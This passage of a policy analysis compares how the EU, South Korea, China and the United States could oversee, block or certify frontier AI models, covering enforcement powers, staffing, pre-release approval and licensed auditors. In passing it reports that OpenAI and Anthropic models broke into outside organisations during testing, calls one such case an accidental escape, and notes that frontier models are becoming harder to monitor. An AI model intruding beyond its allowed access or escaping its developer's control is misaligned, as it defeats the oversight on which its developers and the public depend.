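The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use all the enforcement powers in the table until 2 August 2026.

By then, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus had changed other parts of the timetable. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives all three dates. The amendments did not delay the Commission's powers over frontier models.

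The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

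By October the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

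In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. So after four months, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of its powers.

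### Who regulates what inside the EU

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most of the products that other companies build with them. For example, if a Spanish start-up uses an OpenAI model in a tool that ranks job applicants, the Spanish authorities are responsible for the tool and the Commission for the model. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office supervision of AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose developer made the underlying model. The Office also covers AI systems built into the largest online platforms.

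Member states have chosen different kinds of authority. Spain created an agency only for AI, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), under its digital ministry. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 divides the work between two existing agencies. The National Cybersecurity Agency, which answers to the prime minister, inspects AI systems and can impose penalties. The Agency for Digital Italy oversees the bodies that certify those systems. Italy's inspectors probably know more about hackers, while Spain's may be better at judging whether a recruitment tool treats women unfairly.

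Neither country can order OpenAI or Anthropic to withdraw a general-purpose model. If national inspectors can't get the information they need about the model behind a high-risk product, they can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply it. That is a long wait if a hospital is using the product.

By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 EU member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The delay matters less for frontier models than for other AI systems, because the Commission can act on a model without any national authority.

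### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT writes the detailed standards, receives developers' safety reports and investigates suspected breaches. It can order a company to stop or correct a breach.

Two other bodies advise or support the ministry. The National AI Committee, chaired by the president and renamed the National AI Strategy Committee in 2025, sets overall policy but doesn't rule on individual models. The AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute, studies risks and develops tests but has no power over companies. A developer that disagrees with an official finding therefore knows that the ministry decides, which is clearer than the American arrangement.

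Article 32 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, prepare for accidents and report the results to the ministry. A decree sets the threshold at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and be capable of seriously affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights on a wide scale. When the Act took effect, the ministry said it knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met all these conditions.

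The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine a developer for neglecting Article 32 only if the developer then disobeys an order to correct the violation. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, so companies face no fines before late January 2027. Even then, a large developer would probably spend more on answering the ministry's questions than on the fine.

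The ministry argues in its defence that the Act should promote the industry with as little regulation as possible, and that companies need time to prepare. This is a good reason to be patient with a start-up that sells hiring software, but a weak one for developers of systems above 10^26 operations, who can easily afford lawyers. The law still has some force despite the small fine, because a public order from the ministry could worry a company's customers and investors.

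The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users. A large foreign company without an office in Korea must appoint a local representative if, for example, it has a million daily users there. This gives officials someone to question about an American or Chinese model, but a company that fails to appoint a representative risks only the same small fine.

### What Mythos showed about the EU's reach

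Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, four months before the Commission could demand anything from a developer. The EU therefore had to negotiate for access. Asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, Virkkunen replied that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. She added that developers would have to comply with requests for information and access to models from August, Agence Europe reported.

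Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Lutnick's order of 12 June cut ENISA off, but some private companies that had tested Mythos early, including Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic had promised it. The EU still had no access to a newer version, 5.1 (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI*, 2026).

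The American order explains only 18 days of that wait, because Lutnick lifted it on 30 June. The reason for the rest of the delay is unclear. The American government was reportedly taking control of who could join Anthropic's programme for vetted partners that summer, so the company may not have been free to decide alone.

The Commission gained its power to demand access on 2 August, more than five weeks before ENISA got the model. Press reports describe the access as the result of talks, though the new power may have made Anthropic readier to agree. The power alone might not have let the organisations at risk prepare for the model. It lets the AI Office evaluate a model for compliance or systemic risk, but it doesn't clearly entitle ENISA, or a European hospital, to use the model to find weaknesses in their own networks.

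In her *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen called the Commission's response "immediate" and listed the governments, developers and industries that the Commission had contacted. The word fairly describes the talks, but ENISA didn't have Mythos 5 until five months after the Preview announcement.

The Act also has limits that would remain even if officials acted faster. It applies to models that developers make available in the EU, and a withdrawal order covers only the EU market. If a criminal in another country uses an American model to attack a hospital in Lyon, withdrawing the model in Europe won't stop the attack, and the hospital may lose a tool it was using to defend itself. The Commission has even less control once a developer has published a model's weights, because people can keep their copies.

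European customers still give the Commission some influence over developers abroad. A developer that wants to sell in all 27 countries has to meet the Act's duties, and building one set of safeguards for everyone is often cheaper than building a separate version for Europe. Non-European developers must also appoint a representative in the EU, and the Commission calculates fines on worldwide turnover. Its influence is weakest over a model like Mythos, which the developer offers to only a few chosen customers.

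It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this puts the incidents outside the law. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act does cover testing in real-world conditions, but that means tests a company plans to run outside the laboratory, which doesn't describe an accidental escape well. If the lawyers are right, the regulator can't act on a model that escapes before release, even if it is more powerful than the released models the regulator can act on.

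### Whether the Commission can act fast enough

The American government took Fable 5 offline on the day it decided to act. The European Commission, by contrast, had not opened a formal investigation by early December into an intrusion OpenAI disclosed in July. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post and asked the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

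Some of that delay comes from giving companies a fair hearing. The Act gives developers the same procedural rights as makers of other products (the recital is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*). Officials must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before taking a measure against it, but they can act sooner in urgent cases.

The text of Article 93 would also allow quick action. It requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand mitigation, but doesn't explicitly require one before a restriction or recall. In an emergency, officials might therefore find the harsher measure procedurally easier to justify, though they would still have to convince a court that it was "necessary and appropriate". The Act would be clearer if it provided for a temporary restriction that expires unless the Commission confirms it by a fixed date, similar to the emergency procedure Rasser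 proposed for the United States.

In its guidance on the new powers, the European Commission also calls technical dialogue with developers "a first tool of choice", with formal measures available if dialogue is not enough. Virkkunen said the August requests did not go to every developer because her staff had already been in close contact with some of them. Dialogue can get a fault repaired faster than a lawsuit can, as the voluntary tests in Britain and the United States have done. But by October, OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents had proved insufficient, and the Commission had lost some weeks waiting for them.

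It has since used firmer language. On 11 September, spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and added that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*) considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and advises companies that use American models to prepare a replacement.

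The Commission's record under a similar law, the Digital Services Act, suggests that enforcement needs time. The Act's duties for very large online platforms began to apply in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X. According to Christoph, none of the early proceedings led to a fine in the first year, but platforms began to take the law more seriously. AI developers could respond in the same way, though frontier models change much more in a year than a social network does.

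Officials may also hesitate for political reasons. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the developers that the AI Office supervises are American. The Commission also negotiates trade for the member states, so it has more to lose from such a threat than a regulator with no other job. The Commission will find it harder to apply the law equally to all companies when one company's government can retaliate against European carmakers.

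### Whether the AI Office has enough people

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, recommended concentrating staff on the few developers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. She also argued that the first three to six months of enforcement would set the tone for years.

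The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them joined the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Nobody has done this job before, so the right number is hard to know, but the current teams would struggle to run several investigations at once.

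The AI Office can get help from outside. It can appoint members of the scientific panel to carry out evaluations, and it has hired a lead scientific adviser for testing. It also takes complaints from the public, companies that build on others' models and whistleblowers inside AI companies. A whistleblower can save a small office months of work by telling it which document to request. However, the panel's experts have other jobs and may not be available when a dangerous model appears.

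The shortage matters most when the AI Office needs to check what a developer has told it. In November, Pour Demain, two other organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to the EU's heads of government that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. As Uuk reports, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as how much computing power a company has used and how its model performed in tests. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, up to removing a model from the market. Without its own testers, the AI Office could punish a developer for a false answer only after someone else had discovered it was false.

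## The view that the state should approve models before release

Supporters of prior approval want developers to show a public authority that a model is safe enough, and to wait for its permission before releasing the model. Makers of drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors already work under rules of this kind. In Europe, officials can order a dangerous model off the market, but they have to justify the order first, and the model stays on sale while they do.

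China has the closest equivalent to drug approval for AI, although its officials mostly check the content of a model's answers. In the United States, members of Congress, a think tank and Anthropic have all proposed a legal power to block a release. The two proposals drafted as bills would let a release go ahead unless the government acted, whereas a new drug cannot be sold until the regulator approves it.

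### Why the developer should have to prove safety first

Some harms can't be undone. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot get them back, and a fine will not contain a pathogen that the model helped someone make. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, includes the permanent loss of human control over the future among these harms. He rejects comparisons with workplace accidents and chemical spills, where a government can weigh ordinary harms against benefits and correct its mistakes.

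Governments have often waited for a disaster before creating a regulator. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which the United States created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They doubt that a country could learn the same way from an AI system that had surpassed human intelligence. They would therefore have developers argue for a model's safety before development begins.

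The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for a new model. Testers may find nothing alarming in three weeks but still suspect that a patient attacker would find something. A rule that requires the government to prove danger would let the developer release such a model, while a rule that requires the developer to prove safety would delay it.

Reviewing a model before release delays its benefits, so the case for prior approval also depends on how often a review would prevent a disaster. Suppose each review costs the public $2 billion in delayed benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Reviews would then be worth their cost if they prevented at least one catastrophe for every 500 models reviewed. Nobody knows the real figures, but someone who thinks testers would almost never catch a dangerous model has a good reason to oppose reviews, even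 if they take the danger seriously.

### What China requires before a public launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and cover services for the public in mainland China. As Carvao (2026) explains in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, a provider must complete a security assessment and a filing if its service has "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization". In practice this includes almost any general-purpose chatbot. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model or uses it internally without offering it to the Chinese public.

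The provider applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and submits its own safety assessment, an account of its training data, its instructions to data labellers, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office checks the documents and may test the model. The national CAC then reviews the application and adds successful services to a public list. The law calls this process a filing, but a provider that needs one can't lawfully launch without it, so it works much like an approval. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model usually needs only a simpler registration with the province.

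The pass marks come from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, largely carried its requirements over and took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document gives these figures:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 98% acceptable |
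| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last row sensibly guards against a model passing by refusing everything. Developers also know the pass marks before they apply, whereas the American cyber threshold is classified.

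The CAC reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024. Amodei estimates that China's leading models have stayed within about six to twelve months of the American ones. This is some evidence that a country can review AI services before launch without wrecking its industry, though the Chinese review covers things that are much easier to assess than catastrophic abilities.

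### How far the Chinese rules cover catastrophic risk

TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers violations of "core socialist values", such as content that threatens state power or national unity. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The document also tells providers to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these dangers.

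The existing pass marks would be too weak for questions about weapons. A censor can tolerate an occasional forbidden remark about politics, but one good set of instructions for a weapon may be enough to cause serious harm. If a model refused 95% of forbidden questions and each attempt were independent, someone who asked for help with a pathogen 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰).

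Two later changes gave catastrophic risk more attention. In September 2025, Chinese standards bodies published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added the law's first mention of AI and called for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision. The amendments do not set a capability threshold above which officials must block a model's release.

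Several other bodies share responsibility for AI policy with the CAC. Seven agencies jointly issued the 2023 measures, including the ministries responsible for science, industry and the police. The science ministry's ethics rules require an extra expert review for some kinds of AI research, the industry ministry promotes AI companies and helps write technical standards, and the police investigate cybercrime. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace chaired by Xi Jinping. Another Party commission, created in 2023, directs science and technology policy. A chatbot company must satisfy the CAC, but it is less clear which of these bodies would decide what to do if a Chinese laboratory found that an unreleased model could design a pathogen.

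The measures also work better for services than for downloadable model weights. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of many of their models, and a user abroad who runs a downloaded copy is not using a service the CAC supervises.

Carvao warns American officials against copying a system that mixes safety with industrial strategy and political control. An office that already checks a model's answers for bioweapons advice could easily start checking them for criticism of the government. A legislature can reduce this risk by limiting the office to a short list of physical and cyber dangers and letting a court strike down decisions made on other grounds. China's measures have no such limit, since controlling political content is one of their purposes.

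### Four American proposals for a power to block

Sexton, who advises the think tank Third Way, comes closest to proposing true prior approval. Every developer of a frontier model would have to submit it for review, and a model that failed could not go on sale to the public. The reviewers would consult the intelligence agencies, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Any decision to block a model would expire after a set time. Sexton argues that this would not give the government a new veto because the White House already has one in practice. He leaves open whether CAISI or licensed private auditors would judge the models, and he does not say how safe a model must be to pass.

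Dario Amodei made his proposal on 10 June, two days before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. He wanted qualified outsiders to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" if the testers found unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. He compared this to the FAA's inspections of aircraft (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*). OpenAI had published its own plan eight days before Amodei's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls Anthropic's proposal sharply different, because the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not stop a release.

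Anthropic then turned its ideas into a draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal court to do so. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

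The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The judge would be unlikely to overlook that harm, because Commerce would have to prove a serious risk of it to win. But a judge who was unsure would find only the harms of an order listed in the statute.

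Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar must not be too high to use it when needed. After June, Anthropic had good reason to prefer a judge to a Commerce Secretary. Cimino compared the procedure to existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answered that even for those smaller dangers, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the company. He would let officials take a model down at once and argue in court afterwards.

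The FRONTIER Act, the main bill on frontier models in the U.S. House of Representatives, follows roughly that order. It sets the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, but the Secretary of Commerce could act before any judge had ruled. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but the bill explicitly does not require that official's agreement. An order could also cover a model the company was still developing or using only internally.

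Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March. The developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and Commerce would have to decide within 30 days of the request, by 10 April at the latest. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The order would lapse on 15 April unless Commerce had replaced it with a final order, which needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The developer could not challenge the decision in court until the final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds.

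A safe model could therefore be off the market for six weeks before a judge reviewed the case, and the Secretary could choose the officer who hears it in the meantime. Six weeks is a long time for a company whose lead over its rivals lasts a few months. Under Anthropic's draft, a dangerous model could instead stay available during the legal dispute. That could be far worse, so the FRONTIER Act's approach is better for emergencies, though it would be fairer if a judge could review a provisional order within days.

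| Proposal | Decision-maker | Standard of proof | Deadline | Appeal | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way's vetting | CAISI or licensed auditors | The model is "safe to release" | Blocks must expire, after an unstated time | Not specified | The model waits |
| Amodei's June proposal | A government agency, relying on outside tests | "Unacceptable risks" in four areas | Left to legislation | Left to legislation | The model needs its tests first |
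| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold; no deference to Commerce | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours; Anthropic wants courts to act "quickly" | The developer can oppose the request in court | The model goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with "adequate evidence" if the developer asks for a hearing | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable | Hearing at Commerce, then a federal court in Washington, then the court of appeals | The model goes ahead |

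Both bills put the burden of proof on the government and set thresholds that exclude many risks. Commerce would have struggled to show that the Fable 5 bypass threatened 50 lives or $1 billion, so the June order would probably have failed under either bill.

That might not have stopped the government from using its other powers. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino wrote that the draft doesn't replace export controls or other national security powers. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and would bind the president too. But it would not clearly stop a Commerce Secretary from restricting a model on other grounds, such as the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would use it, which was one of the grounds in the June letter.

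### Where the proposals stand after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Any bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

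LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats on 3 January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. They would lose little progress, and they could add the required pre-release judgment that Sexton found missing.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly close to proposing a bill of their own. It stalled partly because Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which cites anonymous sources from the news outlet Punchbowl. Thune leads the Republican majority until January, after which the talks will have less weight unless Democratic leaders take them up.

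Anthropic's text is still a discussion draft. The company has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, and Cimino conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since gone further than the draft by asking in his November essay for government power over dangerous internal training runs. Members of Congress who want a stronger bill can now cite that essay.

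No bill includes the mandatory review that Third Way proposes, but Congress could still fund part of the plan through an ordinary spending bill. Sexton wants CAISI to receive at least $100 million a year, up from about $15 million, and any office that had to approve every frontier model would need that money.

### How the United States approves a drug

A drug company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to try the drug on people. The first phase of human trials usually involves a few dozen volunteers and is mainly meant to find a safe dose. The second involves up to several hundred patients. The third often involves thousands and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company sends the results to the FDA, which approves the drug if it works and its benefits outweigh its risks. The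 agency aims to finish a standard review in about ten months and a priority review in about six, and it keeps watching for side effects after approval.

Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA had not objected within 60 days. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was unconvinced by the application for a sedative called thalidomide. She kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period each time. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The 1938 rule had worked in this case only because one official persisted. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company needs the FDA's explicit approval.

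The FRONTIER Act applies the FDA's basic test but does not require approval before release. It defines acceptable safety as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Auditors would assess the largest developers against that definition, but a developer could release a model while an audit was under way.

### What would count as a trial

Drug trials measure harm directly. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one such injury. Testers can't measure a model's worst effects, such as terrorist attacks, this way because they can't run a trial that lets terrorists use the model. They have to test for abilities that would make an attack easier and then estimate who would use them.

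Testing a model also differs from testing a drug because attackers adapt to get around a model's safeguards. Fable 5's testers missed a bypass that Amazon's researchers found within days, and a licence would have been based on the same tests.

Supporters can reply that approval never proves a drug harmless either. Sexton describes a finding that a model is safe as an assessment, not a scientific fact, and wants testing to continue after release. A staged launch can also provide some of the evidence that a trial would. Vetted banks and hospitals could use the model for a month while the developer watched for faults and attempted misuse. That would show how the model behaves in ordinary work, but little about what criminals would do with it, because the developer would have excluded them.

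Aircraft and nuclear regulation may offer better precedents than medicine. The FAA approves an aircraft's design separately from its manufacture, so an AI developer might get approval for one version of a model and need it again after a major change. Under the FRONTIER Act, changes such as releasing the weights or letting customers retrain the model could require a new risk assessment. Nuclear operators need a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. Mark and Scher would require approval for training as well as release.

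Requiring approval at the training stage would partly answer Helen Toner's objection that release is the wrong checkpoint. Toner told Axios that people could misuse a model inside the company or leak it to an adversary before its release. But a model that doesn't exist yet is harder to judge, so an early permit would have to depend mainly on the developer's security and its plans for stopping if tests went badly.

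### Who pays for the delay

When the FDA takes too long, patients go without a treatment, and usually nobody knows which of them it would have saved. Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved only in 2026, after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years. AI has the same problem, because a hospital that can't use a new model to find its security flaws may never learn that the model would have prevented a break-in.

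A ten-month review would be far too long for a frontier model, because a rival could release a stronger one in the meantime. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that AI would start to "move at the speed of Washington". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, accepted reviews but wanted them to take days or weeks (Carvao). That is a reasonable target for the tests, since CAISI and the British AISI have already run them in that time. Fixing a serious fault may take longer, so officials should be able to extend the review if they give written reasons.

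Writing the rules may be the slowest part of setting up an approval system. Mark and Scher favour approval but consider the ordinary procedures for making federal regulations its largest practical obstacle. By the time an agency had proposed a test, collected comments and published the final version, developers might have moved on to a different kind of model. Congress could set the approval process and the list of dangers in law and let the agency update the tests quickly. Courts would then have to accept that a developer might face different tests in June from those its rival faced in March.

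Sexton's proposal to give defenders early access would reduce the harm from delaying a model's release, but the public would still lose other benefits, including help with research and education. A fair assessment of a decision to block a model would also count those losses, which officials have little reason to publicise.

### Political favouritism and free speech

The Cato Institute, which fears political favouritism, concedes that an approval system set up by Congress would have to rest on technical grounds, give public reasons and allow appeals. A president who wanted to punish a company could still appoint a compliant director, but that director would have to explain to a judge why one model had failed and a similar one had passed.

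Approval also raises a constitutional question, because American courts are suspicious of any rule that makes people ask permission before they publish. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They expect an approval system with clear criteria and fair procedures to survive even if courts gave a model's development or output more protection. Courts have not settled the matter, and some commenters to the NTIA, in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, argued that publishing weights is protected speech. A rule limited to weapons and cyberattacks would be much easier to defend than one that also covered offensive or misleading answers.

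### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models provide both the best argument for approval before release and the hardest problem for it. Nobody can collect every copy of a published model the way a pharmacy can send back a faulty drug, so officials have to object before publication. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would extend to modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights would probably be free to keep using them.

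The NTIA listed several ways to restrict the publication of model weights, from licences for companies that receive them to a staged release in which more people get access as the evidence improves. It also warned that restrictions could hinder researchers outside the big companies, who use open weights to study safety, and that strict rules could push investment and talent abroad. US restrictions would not remove the risk if other countries with capable developers did not restrict their models.

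That last point matters more now than when the NTIA made it, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. An American approval office could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, but a similar one might appear on a foreign website a few months later. Supporters can fairly answer that hospitals and software companies can use those months to repair the flaws the model would exploit. The delay helps most if defenders get early access to the restricted American model. It helps much less against biological threats, because no one can protect the public from a new pathogen in a few months.

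## The view that licensed private bodies should certify models

An agency that had to approve every frontier model would need to hire scarce experts and keep rewriting its tests. Some reformers would leave that work to private bodies, usually called independent verification organisations. The government would license these bodies and decide how much risk is acceptable, while the bodies would design the tests and examine the developers.

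### Why the examiners might be private

People who can break a frontier model's safeguards can earn far more at an AI company than in the civil service. A private body can use fees from developers to match more of that pay. It can also change a test the same week someone discovers a new kind of attack, without going through slow federal rulemaking. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, calls private organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* also favours licensing auditors over writing detailed technical standards into law.

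The argument about speed is stronger than the one about pay, because Congress could let CAISI pay its experts more, and Trahan's own proposal would do so.

The government would still decide how much danger the public should accept. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, compares verification to a crash test. Under its proposal, CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts, and the companies would have no vote.

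### Ball's proposal of 2025

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this view. Ball wrote it a year before he and Frazier proposed voluntary government testing. Under the framework, a legislature would first set up a commission to license private bodies. Some members would be heads of agencies such as NIST, and Congress and the president would appoint others. Applicants would have to show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry. The commission could investigate the bodies and withdraw their licences, but it would have no general power to write rules for AI. Ball hopes this limit would keep politics out of the commission's work.

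Each developer then chooses whether to seek certification, and from which body. The body publishes its safety and security standards, checks the developer against them and audits it once a year. It certifies the whole company because developers update their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one version would soon be out of date.

In return, a certified developer gets protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. If a criminal used such a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. Ball points out that people defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company either, and he worries that juries with no expertise would otherwise set the first safety standards for AI. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a model that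 escapes during internal use. So OpenAI and Anthropic could still have faced claims over their models' intrusions into outside systems.

A body can cancel the certificate of a developer that breaks its standards. If the body ignores such breaches, the commission can withdraw the body's licence, and every company it certified loses its protection at once. Ball expects this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, because a careful company would not want to lose its protection over a careless competitor's disaster.

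The bargain is hard on victims, who would often be unable to find the criminal or collect any money. Ball suggests softer versions. Full protection could apply only to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise. That presumption would be fairer to the hospital, but Ball accepts that some developers might then not join. A voluntary scheme may also miss the developers that most need checking, since a company with poor safeguards has good reason to avoid an audit.

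### Auditors that developers must hire but need not obey

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft by Trahan, a Democrat, and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte, would make verification compulsory. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI and give it access to their staff, systems and unredacted records. The draft would protect the auditors from lawsuits, rather than the developers as Ball proposed. Auditors would be immune from claims for losses caused by models they had audited, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

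The auditor could recommend changes, and the developer would have to report what action, "if any", it had taken in response. Transformer noted that the draft doesn't force companies to follow their auditors' advice. A company could be fined up to $1 million a day for having no auditor or for denying its auditor access, but not for rejecting the auditor's recommendations. Some advice might later become binding, because the draft directs CAISI to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it doesn't specify those circumstances.

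The sponsors never introduced the draft as a bill. In July they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, which includes a revised version of the draft's auditing scheme. The Act requires licensed verification only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller frontier developers above a lower threshold need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety policies, but the auditor does not need a licence.

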